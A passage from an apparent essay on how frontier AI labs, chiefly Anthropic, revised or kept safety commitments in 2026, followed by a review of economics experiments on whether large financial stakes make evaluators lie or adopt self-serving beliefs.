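Anthropic (2026) gave both kinds of reason when it announced the rewrite. It said its danger thresholds had proved much vaguer than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but US policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards it expected to need later might also be impossible for one company alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security against state hackers "currently not possible".

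The vague thresholds are a good reason for Anthropic's move from fixed tests to broader arguments about risk, but not for dropping its commitment to pause. Until then, when the company could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had added the safeguards as a precaution, at what it called reasonable cost, and it could have continued to do so.

Anthropic has pointed to competition as the reason for dropping the pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. According to the news site Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. The dangers that the promise addressed had not gone away, and Anthropic would probably have kept it if doing so had carried no disadvantage. This is the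 clearest case in the record of company-level erosion as defined so far.

Anthropic makes the serious counterargument that a careful lab pausing alone would give the lead to the least careful labs and lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. If so, the old promise was a mistake, and correcting it does not count as eroding a safety commitment.

The race model can test that argument. When the two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 50%. If one switches to full safety and the other doesn't react, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%, and the risk falls to about 44%. But if the other team believes the pledge and responds to it, it can raise its own safety level and still be more likely to win. At safety level s, its chance of winning is 1 − s²/2, so it maximizes its chance of winning without a disaster,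 s(1 − s²/2), by choosing an s of about 0.82. The risk then drops to roughly 12%, and the careful team still wins a third of the time.

In the model, a lone pledge makes everyone safer as long as the rival fears disaster. The result reverses if the rival never takes precautions. The first team's best response is then a safety level of one third, which leaves a 93% risk of disaster. If it insists on full safety, it always loses to the rival and disaster is certain. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how reckless it thinks its competitors are, or on the good it does by staying at the frontier, which the model leaves out. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

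Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that it might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would step in before they were needed. It still made an unconditional promise, so people who relied on the old policy had reason to feel let down, whatever the merits of the new one.

In Anthropic's favour, it changed the rule before the higher levels applied to any model, and it explained the change publicly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought the company had basically given up on hard commitments, but he preferred an open retreat to a quiet edit just before a release.

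The remaining promises to delay depend on the definition of a highly capable model, which Anthropic edited in July 2026. Under the new wording, a model does not cross the threshold just because AI is making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Progress must have sped up, or be about to, compared with its earlier pace. If AI tools doubled the output of the company's researchers while other sources of progress dried up, the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that it wants the threshold to catch runaway acceleration rather than a steady trend. That is sensible, but the edit also makes it less likely that the promises to delay will ever apply.

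The same revision narrowed access to the complete risk reports within Anthropic. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to see them. Now the company must show them to at least 200 employees and give the others a lightly redacted version. It cited sensitive information and its own growth as reasons. Security is a fair concern, but fewer people will be able to notice if a report understates a risk.

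### Promises kept, and a delay

Companies have also kept promises and copied one another's precautions. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in 2025, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons, and it says its policy forced it to build them. It also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own.

That timing alone would not show that anyone copied Anthropic, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy. This gives some support to Amodei's idea of a race to the top, at least for paperwork and testing methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions how the race works in hiring. Applicants may name a safety practice as their reason for wanting to work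 at Anthropic because they think it will help them get hired, and the companies they turn down then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

Delays are better evidence of a company's commitment to safety than paperwork because they can lose the company its lead. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced it had pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows instructions and human values. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from model-building teams to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.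 Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company could extend the delay in January if it was unhappy with its progress.

News reports disagree about what Anthropic delayed. Nolan describes a delay to training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A lab gives up more by delaying training, because if it delays only a release, it can still use the model internally, perhaps to help build the next one.

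Nothing in the remaining written policy seems to have forced the decision, so it is evidence that a company can be more careful than its promises require. It is weaker evidence of willingness to sacrifice, because Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have welcomed a company that takes security seriously, or concluded that a model worth protecting so carefully must be very powerful. Rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have moved the price. Whatever the cause, the staff and founders who held shares were richer that morning, so the episode cannot show what they would accept if a delay made them poorer.

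Anthropic's decision in spring 2026 to keep Mythos from the public because of its hacking skills is ambiguous in the same way. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the decision fits a pattern that makes some researchers wary. Two months after that decision, the company called for the option of a pause in AI development, days after confidentially filing to go public. Warning that a product is dangerously capable also advertises it, but the warning can still be true, and withholding a finished product gives up sales that an advertiser would normally want.

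Amodei makes the wider claim that Anthropic has repeatedly put its mission ahead of revenue. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision.

### Asking for rules that bind everyone

For much of 2026, lab leaders asked governments to slow all the labs down together. In June, Anthropic wrote that "it would be good for the world" to be able to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 lab employees asked the US government for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On one Saturday in September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026,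 *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

The race model explains why a company that refuses to slow down alone might still sincerely support a law that slows everyone. In the two-team case with e = 1, each team has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If a law forced both teams to take every precaution, each would still win half the time, but the winner's AI would always work, so each team's expected payoff would double to 0.5.

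Amodei set out five elements for such a law in November. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models and submit to outside testing and audits. They would also host evaluators with employee-like access. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build ever more capable successors without much human involvement. The final element would govern the overall pace of frontier development. He suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

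He still opposes a complete halt to AI development. He thinks a general pause is infeasible, would let authoritarian states develop the technology first and would forgo great benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But the company's leaders would decide whether that condition had been met, and holding shares gives them a reason to decide that it had not.

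Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) had described Trump and Congress as in no hurry to act on the September appeals, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" for the new proposals outside Anthropic.

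#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In October he had attacked a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he argued that a fixed threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

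His worry has a sound economic basis. A $20 million audit is trivial for a company worth a trillion dollars but ruinous for a start-up that has raised $50 million. Computing power also gets cheaper, so a threshold that only a few very large companies cross today may apply to much smaller firms in a few years. Lawmakers could raise the threshold as the frontier advances, or exempt companies below a certain size. Anthropic's safety policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, so it would be reasonable to ask the company to support such a change.

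Other parts of the plan are hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. An industry that wants lenient rules usually asks for a weak national law that overrides stricter state laws, and for protection from lawsuits if it complies. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei instead wants federal law to be mainly a minimum, leaves states free to go further in most areas, and says that obeying the law should not shield a company that fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, strongly agrees with him on both points.

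Sacks's complaint is also evidence about whether Anthropic says one thing in public and another in private. If the company wrote the draft, its lobbyists were asking for rules that a prominent critic found too broad. That counts against the strong version of the erosion view, which predicts that labs will work behind the scenes to weaken binding laws. But this is only one bill, and a rule can burden small competitors while requiring little of Anthropic beyond what it already does.

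In most versions of the race model, fewer teams means less risk, so a law that drove small developers out of frontier development could both enrich the incumbents and make the race safer. Evidence that Anthropic would profit from its proposal therefore does not show that the proposal is bad for safety, but it does give legislators a reason to have someone else write the details. Karpf, who thinks the present race for market share is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, holds a similar position.

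Rivals outside the law's reach are a harder problem. Suppose American labs are six months ahead of a foreign lab and each new model brings a 75-day wait. If the foreign lab never waits and nothing else holds it back, the waits could use up the lead within three generations of models. Amodei proposes negotiating with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips. If the restrictions work, American labs can wait without losing their lead. Otherwise, Congress will face the choice Anthropic faced in February 2026 and may well make the same decision.

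Sacks offered a simpler alternative in September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the labs to slow down on their own and stop asking for something in return, with product liability to keep them in line. Liability works best when a victim can show who caused the harm and the company can afford to pay. A catastrophe could bankrupt a lab long before it had paid for all the harm.

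His challenge to the labs is still fair, since nothing stops a company from waiting before the law requires it. Anthropic has announced a trial of the waiting period on itself, but for 14 days instead of 60 to 90. A short trial may be a sensible way to find out whether the procedure works. Unless Anthropic lengthens it, however, the company will wait less than a quarter as long as it wants the law to require of everyone.

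## Do larger payments change what people do or what they believe?

An evaluator with millions of dollars in shares can fail the public by approving a model she thinks is unsafe, because an honest report would cost her too much. She can also fail it by convincing herself that the model is safe. Economists have tested the first possibility many times, mostly by checking whether people lie more when lying pays more. They have studied the second less, though it probably describes AI companies better.

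### Lying for one dollar or fifty

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) devised the usual test of whether people lie for money. Each participant rolls a die in private and reports the number. Higher numbers earn more, except that a six earns nothing. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but a large honest group would report each number about equally often, so a surplus of fours and fives shows how much the group lied. About a fifth of people lied to get the highest payment, 39% were honest, and another fifth lied only partly, for example by claiming a four when a five would have paid more.

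*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 people in 47 countries. It scaled the reports so that 0 is what an honest group would earn on average and 1 is the most that anyone could earn. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid a dollar per point, an honest group would average $3.50, a group that always reported a six would average $6, and these people would average about $4.09.

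The most that a lie could earn ranged from a few cents to $50, and the size of the prize made almost no difference. An extra dollar lowered the average on this scale by 0.005 in comparisons between studies and raised it by 0.003 in comparisons within the same study. Abeler and colleagues concluded that even larger prizes were unlikely to make everyone lie. That may be right, but these figures aren't enough to establish it, because an effect too small to notice over $50 could still be large over $50,000. At 0.003 per dollar, another $255 would raise the average from 0.234 to 1, though the effect is unlikely to stay linear that far.

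The $50 prize comes from one experiment in San Diego, which Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) described in *Incentives and cheating*. In the basic game, people who reported rolling a five won the prize, and everyone else got nothing. In another version, participants first did 15 minutes of dull typing for no pay, which the researchers thought might give them an excuse to cheat. In the other two versions, players thought of a number, rolled the die, and said whether the two matched. Even a hidden camera couldn't expose a lie, because only the player knew the number. The table shows the share of people who claimed each prize, with 75 people in each cell. If everyone were honest, that share would be about 17%.

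| Game | $1 | $5 | $20 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the roll | 25% | 29% | 33% | 23% |
| Report the roll after unpaid typing | 32% | 32% | 32% | 29% |
| Match a number in your head | 32% | 47% | 41% | 49% |
| Match a number, or another player gets the prize | 28% | 29% | 49% | 49% |

When the prize was $50, about 8% of the people who had lost lied in the basic game, compared with about 39% when only the player knew the number. In both versions where a lie could not be exposed, more people claimed to have won when the prize was larger. The increase from $1 to $50 is only just statistically significant in the simpler of these versions, but the two together give strong evidence of an increase. In the last version, lying took the prize from another participant, and this did not clearly deter people.

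Kajackaite and Gneezy explain the results by proposing that people lie when the gain outweighs their aversion to lying plus their fear of exposure. A bigger prize increases the gain but also the fear, because an offer of $50 for a die roll looks odd, so the two effects can cancel. Without that fear, a bigger prize leads more people to lie. When the researchers asked a seminar audience of more than 100, all but one said they would lie if the benefit were large enough. Still, most players did not lie even for $50, and the researchers wondered what they would have done for $500.

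Fear of exposure may also explain a result from Rennes, reported in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior* (Le Maux, Masclet and Necker, 2021). In the experiment, 560 people played 20 rounds on computers that recorded the true number. They lied much less when the top prize was €24 a round than when it was €6 or €0.60. They said afterwards that they had not worried about punishment, but they may still have disliked the thought of someone seeing the lie.

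Follow-up experiments by Abeler and colleagues suggest that people want both to be honest and to look honest. The researchers raised the chance of drawing a winning result from 10% to 60%, which made a claim to have won less suspicious, and the share of losers who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points.

Large payments seem more likely to make safety evaluators dishonest about their opinions than about test scores, because others can check the scores. Scores are logged, and an employee who fakes one risks a career. But when an evaluator says the remaining risk is acceptable, nobody else can see whether she believes it, just as nobody else can see the number in the player's head. And if most models pass, one more pass attracts little attention.

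Payment may also have a greater effect when lying is allowed. Kajackaite and Gneezy describe an experiment by Gibson and colleagues (2013) in which participants played chief executives announcing quarterly earnings. A false announcement always paid 1.5 Swiss francs, while an honest one paid between 0.3 and 1.5. The share who lied rose from 18% to 79% as the payment for honesty fell. The experimenters had said that the false announcement was legal, which probably made lying feel like an ordinary business choice. An AI lab employee who overstates her confidence in a safeguard may also be acting legally.

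### What people give up when more is at stake

Rahwan, Hauser and colleagues (2018), in *High stakes*, repeated the 500-fold comparison of prizes with a large online sample and again found that cheating barely changed. But people who resisted the temptation to cheat at high stakes later gave a smaller share of their earnings to charity. The researchers interpreted this as moral licensing, one of the explanations suggested for the students in Zurich whose price varied from round to round. If they are right, an employee who has turned down one large temptation may be less careful about the next decision. However, people tend to give away a smaller share of a larger sum even without a temptation to cheat, which could also explain the result.

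Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, pooled 31 comparisons of large and small sums, with 3,233 people. In the dictator game, one person divides money with another, who has to accept the split. People offered a slightly smaller share when the sum was larger (d = 0.14). In the ultimatum game, the other person can refuse, leaving both with nothing, and the size of the sum made almost no difference to the share offered (d = 0.02). Fear of refusal may have kept offers up. The dictator game is the closer comparison to a careless AI release, because the people harmed would have no chance to refuse the release.

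Most of the "large" sums were small. The median was $20 in the dictator game and $100 in the ultimatum game. Larney and colleagues also estimated how the effect in the dictator game grows with the gap between the sums:

d = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(larger sum ÷ smaller sum)

A hundredfold gap in payment gives a d of about 0.44, close to a medium effect. The gap between $20 and $10 million would give a very large effect, 1.34, but it is far outside the data because no dictator experiment in the set used more than a hundredfold gap. The slope also depends a good deal on one experiment with 45 people, which found an effect of 1.10. A companion experiment with the same sums found −0.10.

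A few studies have tested generosity with large sums. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, asked people what share of a lottery prize they would donate if they won. The share fell as the prize rose from €5 to €100 to €1,000, and at €1,000 hardly anyone offered to donate everything. But people still promised about 20% of the €1,000, which was roughly a month's salary for their age group. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* followed 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from two wealthy donors. Recipients spent more than $6,400 on average in ways that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 on charity. Half had to share their spending on Twitter, which made little difference. The study had no comparison group with a smaller gift, so it shows that people can be generous with $10,000 but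 not whether larger sums make them less generous.

#### A game show with real money

The British game show *Golden Balls* offered even larger sums. Its last two contestants each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. A contestant who cares only about money therefore never does worse by stealing.

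Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied 574 finalists on a television game show who chose whether to split a jackpot or try to take all of it. The jackpots averaged more than $20,000 and reached about $175,000, and 53% of finalists chose to split. With a $20,000 jackpot and a 53% chance that the other person splits, splitting earns $5,300 less on average than stealing. The share who split fell as the jackpot rose to about the median of £4,300, then levelled off at around 45%. This is the best evidence that people can show restraint when large sums are at stake, though the finalists had just talked face to face and were choosing in front of a television audience.

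Contestants were unusually cooperative over jackpots of hundreds or thousands of pounds, probably because these seemed small compared with what they might have played for. The researchers call such sums "big peanuts". Similarly, an employee at a frontier lab whose colleagues have $100 million may find it easier to risk $1 million than an outsider would expect. She may also feel poor by comparison, which could make her less willing to risk it.

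#### Does the harm grow with the money?

Le Maux and colleagues mention another encouraging result, that people return lost wallets more often when the wallets contain more money. Cohn and colleagues (2019), in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner about 40% of the time if the wallet held no money and 51% if it held about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also tested wallets with about $94, the rate rose to 72%.

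But keeping a fuller wallet also hurts its owner more. In the games, stealing a larger jackpot likewise takes more from the other finalist, and a larger gift does more good. At a lab, the value of an evaluator's shares can rise tenfold while the danger of the model she is evaluating stays the same. Most experiments on stakes are therefore weak evidence of what happens when only the temptation grows.

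The experiments on reservation prices are more relevant because they hold the harm fixed. In the Amsterdam vaccine study, people deciding alone were far more willing to cancel a donation for 1.50 euros than for 20 cents. So the size of the payment clearly matters when the harm is constant, even if it hardly affects whether people lie about a die roll. But no experiment involves a harm nearly as serious as those AI companies say they fear, and some people would refuse to help cause a disaster for any sum.

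### Lying together

Staff at a lab seldom decide alone. One person runs a test, another writes the report and a third approves it. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 123 experimental conditions, covering 10,923 people, in which groups could lie for a shared gain. In a common version, one person rolls a die and reports the number, then a second person does the same. They earn money only if the reported numbers match, and higher pairs pay more. Honest pairs match one time in six. The first player can raise the possible payment by claiming a six, but unless the second player really rolls a six, the pair gets paid only if the second player lies too.

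Across these experiments, groups lied more when the financial incentives were higher. People also lied more when their partners did and as the task went on. Leib and colleagues suggest that helping a partner gives people a reason to lie that feels generous. Someone who approves a doubtful safety report can tell herself that she is protecting her colleagues' shares as well as her own. But people lied less when outsiders would suffer, which is somewhat reassuring because outsiders would bear most of the harm from an unsafe model.

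The effect of incentives is less certain than the large pool of experiments suggests, because experiments that paid more may also have differed in other ways. Kajackaite and Gneezy note that lying did not change when one team doubled the payment in a two-person dice game.

### How far to trust these results

Research on dishonesty has had serious reliability problems. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) collected 286 test results from 99 articles and found that 69% were statistically significant. From the pattern of those results, he estimated that only about 8% of all tests run, including unpublished ones, would have been significant. This suggests heavy publication bias, meaning that positive results were published and many negative ones were not. If the significant studies were repeated exactly, he would expect about 38% to succeed (plausible range 26%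 to 49%). In 11 of the 61 articles with more than one test, the results were too uniform to be believable.

Bartoš coded the results alone and covered only articles from before 2019. His conclusions still held when he replaced a quarter of the results with simulated ones from sound studies.

Publication bias usually exaggerates effects, so it probably doesn't explain the finding that stakes barely matter. Larney and colleagues looked for it in the giving experiments and found no sign of it. Early researchers were pleased to report that stakes made no difference, sometimes after running studies too small to detect one, so the greater danger is that small studies missed a real effect. With 75 people for each prize, Kajackaite and Gneezy could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Publication bias is a better reason to doubt striking positive results, such as the one on moral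 licensing.

Averages across many studies can also combine dissimilar studies and give one study too much weight. In *Meaningless Means #3* (2023), the blog Data Colada criticised a different pool of 558 dishonesty results, which Gerlach and colleagues had published in 2019. The pool combined results from students playing for cash with results from 12 Franciscan nuns. One study, which tested whether people would lie for a chocolate, counted as 48 results because it covered three conditions in each of 16 countries. Counting it once would have raised the average rate of lying in coin-flip tasks from 30% to 35%. Gerlach and colleagues corrected some errors and agreed that controlled experiments are a better guide to causes.

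The data that Abeler and colleagues pooled also include the chocolate study, which accounts for only about 3% of the people. They found that people give up three quarters of the possible gain, but that figure depends on which experiments researchers had run, and it could have been different with other prizes or participants. Comparing prizes within one experiment avoids this problem, so the San Diego results deserve more weight than their small numbers alone would justify.

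Journals have also retracted prominent papers in this field, including one that reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top. Bartoš lists three retractions. None of the three was about the size of payments, and none is in the pool of 90 studies. A well-known 2008 paper by Mazar and colleagues found less cheating at higher pay. It has not been retracted, but a large study failed to replicate a different experiment from it. The argument that stakes have little effect on lying about die rolls does not rely on the 2008 paper.

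### Coming to believe what pays

An evaluator deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon can reach a convenient answer without knowingly lying, because she has incomplete tests, conflicting opinions and no agreed threshold. People who roll a die, by contrast, know what number came up, so they know when they misreport it.

Lying and believing are hard to tell apart even in the die games. A player who has to remember a number she thought of may half persuade herself that it was the winning one. Kajackaite and Gneezy accept that this could explain some of the extra claims, but argue that it cannot explain why claims rose with the prize. It might, though, because a larger prize also gives players a stronger reason to misremember in their favor. In the experiment by Rahwan and colleagues, people who cheated as much as possible felt more immoral a day later than they had just afterwards,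 perhaps because they no longer believed their excuses.

#### Reading the same case from opposite sides

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of bargaining experiments that provide the best evidence on self-serving belief. Pairs of participants read the same papers from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for a close guess. They then had 30 minutes to settle, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 in real money.

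When participants learned their role before reading the papers, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged $18,555 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When participants learned their role after reading, the gap was only $6,936, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Both groups had the same financial interests when they guessed, so the difference came mainly from how they had read the evidence. People who already knew their side seem to have given more weight to the facts that helped them.

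Warning people about this bias did not reduce it. They expected it to affect their opponents but not themselves. In another experiment, having people list the weaknesses of their own case cut the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%. The Anthropic employees who discussed their shares openly were aware of their conflict of interest, but that does not mean they had corrected for it.

*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) varied timing in the same way. Participants advised a client on which of two investments to choose, and earned a commission if they recommended a particular one. Some learned about the commission before they assessed the investments, and others only afterwards. Those who knew from the start recommended the investment with the commission considerably more often, even though both groups stood to earn the same amount. The timing should not have mattered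 if advisers were simply lying for money. People seem to find it harder to give bad advice once they have formed an honest opinion.

Most lab employees are like the adviser who knows about the commission from the start, because they receive equity when they join, before they evaluate models.

#### Choosing what to learn

Payment can also affect what information people look for. In *An Offer You Can't Refuse?* (2017), later revised as *Can Incentives Cause Harm?*, the economist Sandro Ambuehl offered people money to eat insects. Before deciding, they could watch a video with reasons to eat insects or one with reasons not to. In two experiments, with 671 and 406 participants, people who were offered more money chose the encouraging video more often.

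Ambuehl showed that this can be rational, even though it looks like self-deception. Suppose a deal is equally likely to be harmless or to cost you $100, and you can consult one of two advisers. The cautious adviser warns you off every harmful deal and half of the harmless ones. The encouraging adviser approves every harmless deal and half of the harmful ones.

If the deal pays $20, the cautious adviser is worth $5 on average, and the encouraging one is worth nothing because you should refuse the deal even if she approves it. If the deal pays $60, the encouraging adviser is worth $20 and the cautious one only $15, because wrongly turning down a harmless deal now forgoes more money. A sensible person would switch to the encouraging adviser, and would then accept half of the harmful deals instead of none.

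Ambuehl found that some participants made bad decisions, but not that higher pay increased those mistakes in a way that would justify limiting pay. But his participants had to eat the insects themselves, whereas an evaluator at an AI company receives the payment while the public bears most of the risk. She may look for information in a way that serves her own interests but is bad for everyone else, even if every inference she draws from that information is correct.

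### Is belief the bigger danger at a lab?

There are good reasons to think that larger payments change what people believe. The die-roll results show that many people will give up money to avoid an outright lie. A convenient belief is more attractive because it brings the same reward without the guilt. Safety evidence is also ambiguous enough to allow such a belief, and experience will seldom correct an evaluator who has fooled herself. If each release carries a 1% chance of disaster, about 99 out of 100 careless approvals will turn out fine, and each may make the next one feel more reasonable.

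Labs differ from these experiments in ways that could reduce bias. Several evaluators can look at the same evidence, and some will have joined because they fear AI disasters, which biases them in the other direction. Expertise can help people spot weak arguments, but it can also help them justify the conclusion they want. Colleagues correct one another's biases only if their interests differ, and almost all employees at Anthropic and OpenAI hold shares in their employer.

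The belief experiments show that having a stake slants judgement and, in Ambuehl's case, that a larger payment slants the search for information. They do not establish how much more biased people become at $10 million than at $10. In the lawsuit experiment, the bias was strong even though the whole claim was worth only $10 in real money. If a few dollars and a side to be on are enough to bias people, cutting an evaluator's grant from $10 million to $1 million may do little to make her impartial, and removing her stake in the answer would do more.

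### From fifty dollars to ten million

The median Anthropic employee's holding is worth roughly $10 million at the offer price, according to the outside estimates given earlier. The table compares that with the largest sums in some of these studies.

| Study | Largest sum | $10 million is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Kajackaite and Gneezy, lying about a die | $50 | 200,000 |
| Brañas-Garza and colleagues, sharing a lottery prize | €1,000 | about 8,500 |
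| *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, spending a gift | $10,000 | 1,000 |
| Van den Assem and colleagues, splitting a jackpot | about $175,000 | 57 |

Because of the gap in the top row, nobody has the evidence to say how many people would lie for millions of dollars. In the game where players keep a number in their heads, about 18% of losing players lied for $1 and 39% for $50. If everyone has a price for lying, and the logarithms of those prices follow a bell curve, these figures imply that about 95% of people would lie for $10 million. But the same figures also fit the possibility that 60% of people would never lie at any price, in which case the share who lie would stay near 40%.

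The experiments show that some people stay honest even when lying would earn them money. They also make it unlikely that honesty drops sharply at a modest sum such as $20. They cannot show that people who turn down $50 to stay honest would also turn down a far larger sum.

For many decisions, though, the relevant amount is the expected loss from that decision, not the full value of the grant. The junior tester described earlier, whose objection would probably not stop the launch, faced an expected loss of only $10,000. That is within the range of the game show and the cash gifts, where many people still gave up a lot for others. An executive who holds $1 billion in shares and can stop the launch alone would lose $100 million if the delay cut the share price by 10%, and no experiment has tested stakes close to that.

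## Does well-paid work change people or select them?

In the experiments on payment, researchers decided how much money each participant was offered. AI lab staff, by contrast, applied for their jobs and were selected. If they care less about harm than outsiders do, the lab may have changed them, or it may have hired people who never cared much.

### Why disliked work pays more

Adam Smith noticed in 1776 that actors and opera singers earned exorbitant sums partly because the public looked down on their trade. If the prejudice faded, he thought, more people would apply and the pay would fall. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, put this idea into a simple model. A worker accepts a job if

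w − c − θ × I ≥ u

where w is the wage, c is the cost of the effort, I is how immoral people consider the job, θ is the worker's own aversion to immoral work, and u is the value of the best alternative.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara each have an alternative worth $30 an hour and need another $10 an hour to make up for the effort. All three will do an ordinary job (I = 0) for $40. If the job has an immorality of 10 (I = 10), Ana, who does not mind such work (θ = 0), will still accept $40. Ben minds somewhat (θ = 1) and needs at least $50, while Clara minds a lot (θ = 3) and needs at least $70. An employer that needs two people and pays them equally has to offer $50, and hires Ana and Ben. Ana then earns $10 an hour more than she would have settled for, only because the other two object to the work. An employer that needs one person can hire Ana for $40 and pays no premium. One that needs all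 three has to pay $70 and hires everyone, regardless of how much they mind the work.

High pay does not by itself draw in unscrupulous people. Raising the wage from $50 to $70 adds Clara to the pool, and the interviews then determine whom the employer hires. When people think a job does good, higher pay brings in those who care less about that good. If I is −10, Clara will work for $10, Ben for $30 and Ana for $40, so Ana joins the pool only when the wage is high. People who fear that Anthropic's fortunes will attract less committed staff assume that recruits think its work does good. Among people who think all frontier labs are harmful, higher pay would tend to bring in some who had stayed away on principle.

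### Wages in Switzerland and in a laboratory

Schneider and colleagues asked people in Switzerland to rate the morality of various industries, and compared the ratings with wages from a national labour survey. Among industries the researchers picked, those rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 14.8% more, after adjusting for age, experience, managerial duties and other differences. When assistants who did not know the research question picked the industries, the premium was 7.4% using students' ratings and 9.1% using ratings from a broadly representative sample. These lower figures are more trustworthy, although industries such as lending may also pay well for reasons the study did not measure. Premiums of this size could explain only a small part of what frontier labs pay.

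A laboratory experiment can hold those other reasons constant. In 2017, researchers had 240 students in Zurich report die rolls to another participant. A lie could earn the student money at the expense of that participant and a UNICEF malaria fund. The researchers classed the 66 students who lied for gain as less scrupulous and the other 174 as more scrupulous.

The students then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for work as advisers. In some groups, advisers had to recommend a harmless option to a client. In others, they had to recommend the one option that would cost both the client and the malaria fund money, while assuring the client that it would save the most children. The less scrupulous students offered to do this dishonest work 90.6% of the time, and the rest 61.6%. Almost everyone offered to do the honest work. The wage for honest work settled near 2.90 francs per round,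 and the dishonest work paid about 2.60 francs more.

After every round, students who had refused saw the others' photographs and earnings, but the wage premium still grew over the session and the hiring gap between the two kinds of student did not shrink. This is some evidence against the idea that seeing colleagues profit weakens people's scruples, though one session may not show what happens over a career.

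In a survey some days earlier, the same students had said how willing they would be to work for 26 well-known companies and in 20 industries. The less scrupulous ones were more willing to do work that other people saw as immoral. The students had nothing at stake when they answered, but their answers did match their behaviour in the experiment. Those who more often took the dishonest job had also expressed more interest in industries with a bad reputation.

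### Taking a bad job to soften it

Someone may turn down a harmful job to reduce the harm, or because they don't want to be the person who does it. A second experiment, with 354 people in 2023, separated the two motives. The researchers fixed the number of jobs and had a computer fill any that people refused. Refusing a job therefore didn't reduce the harm, and the excuse that the job would be done anyway was true.

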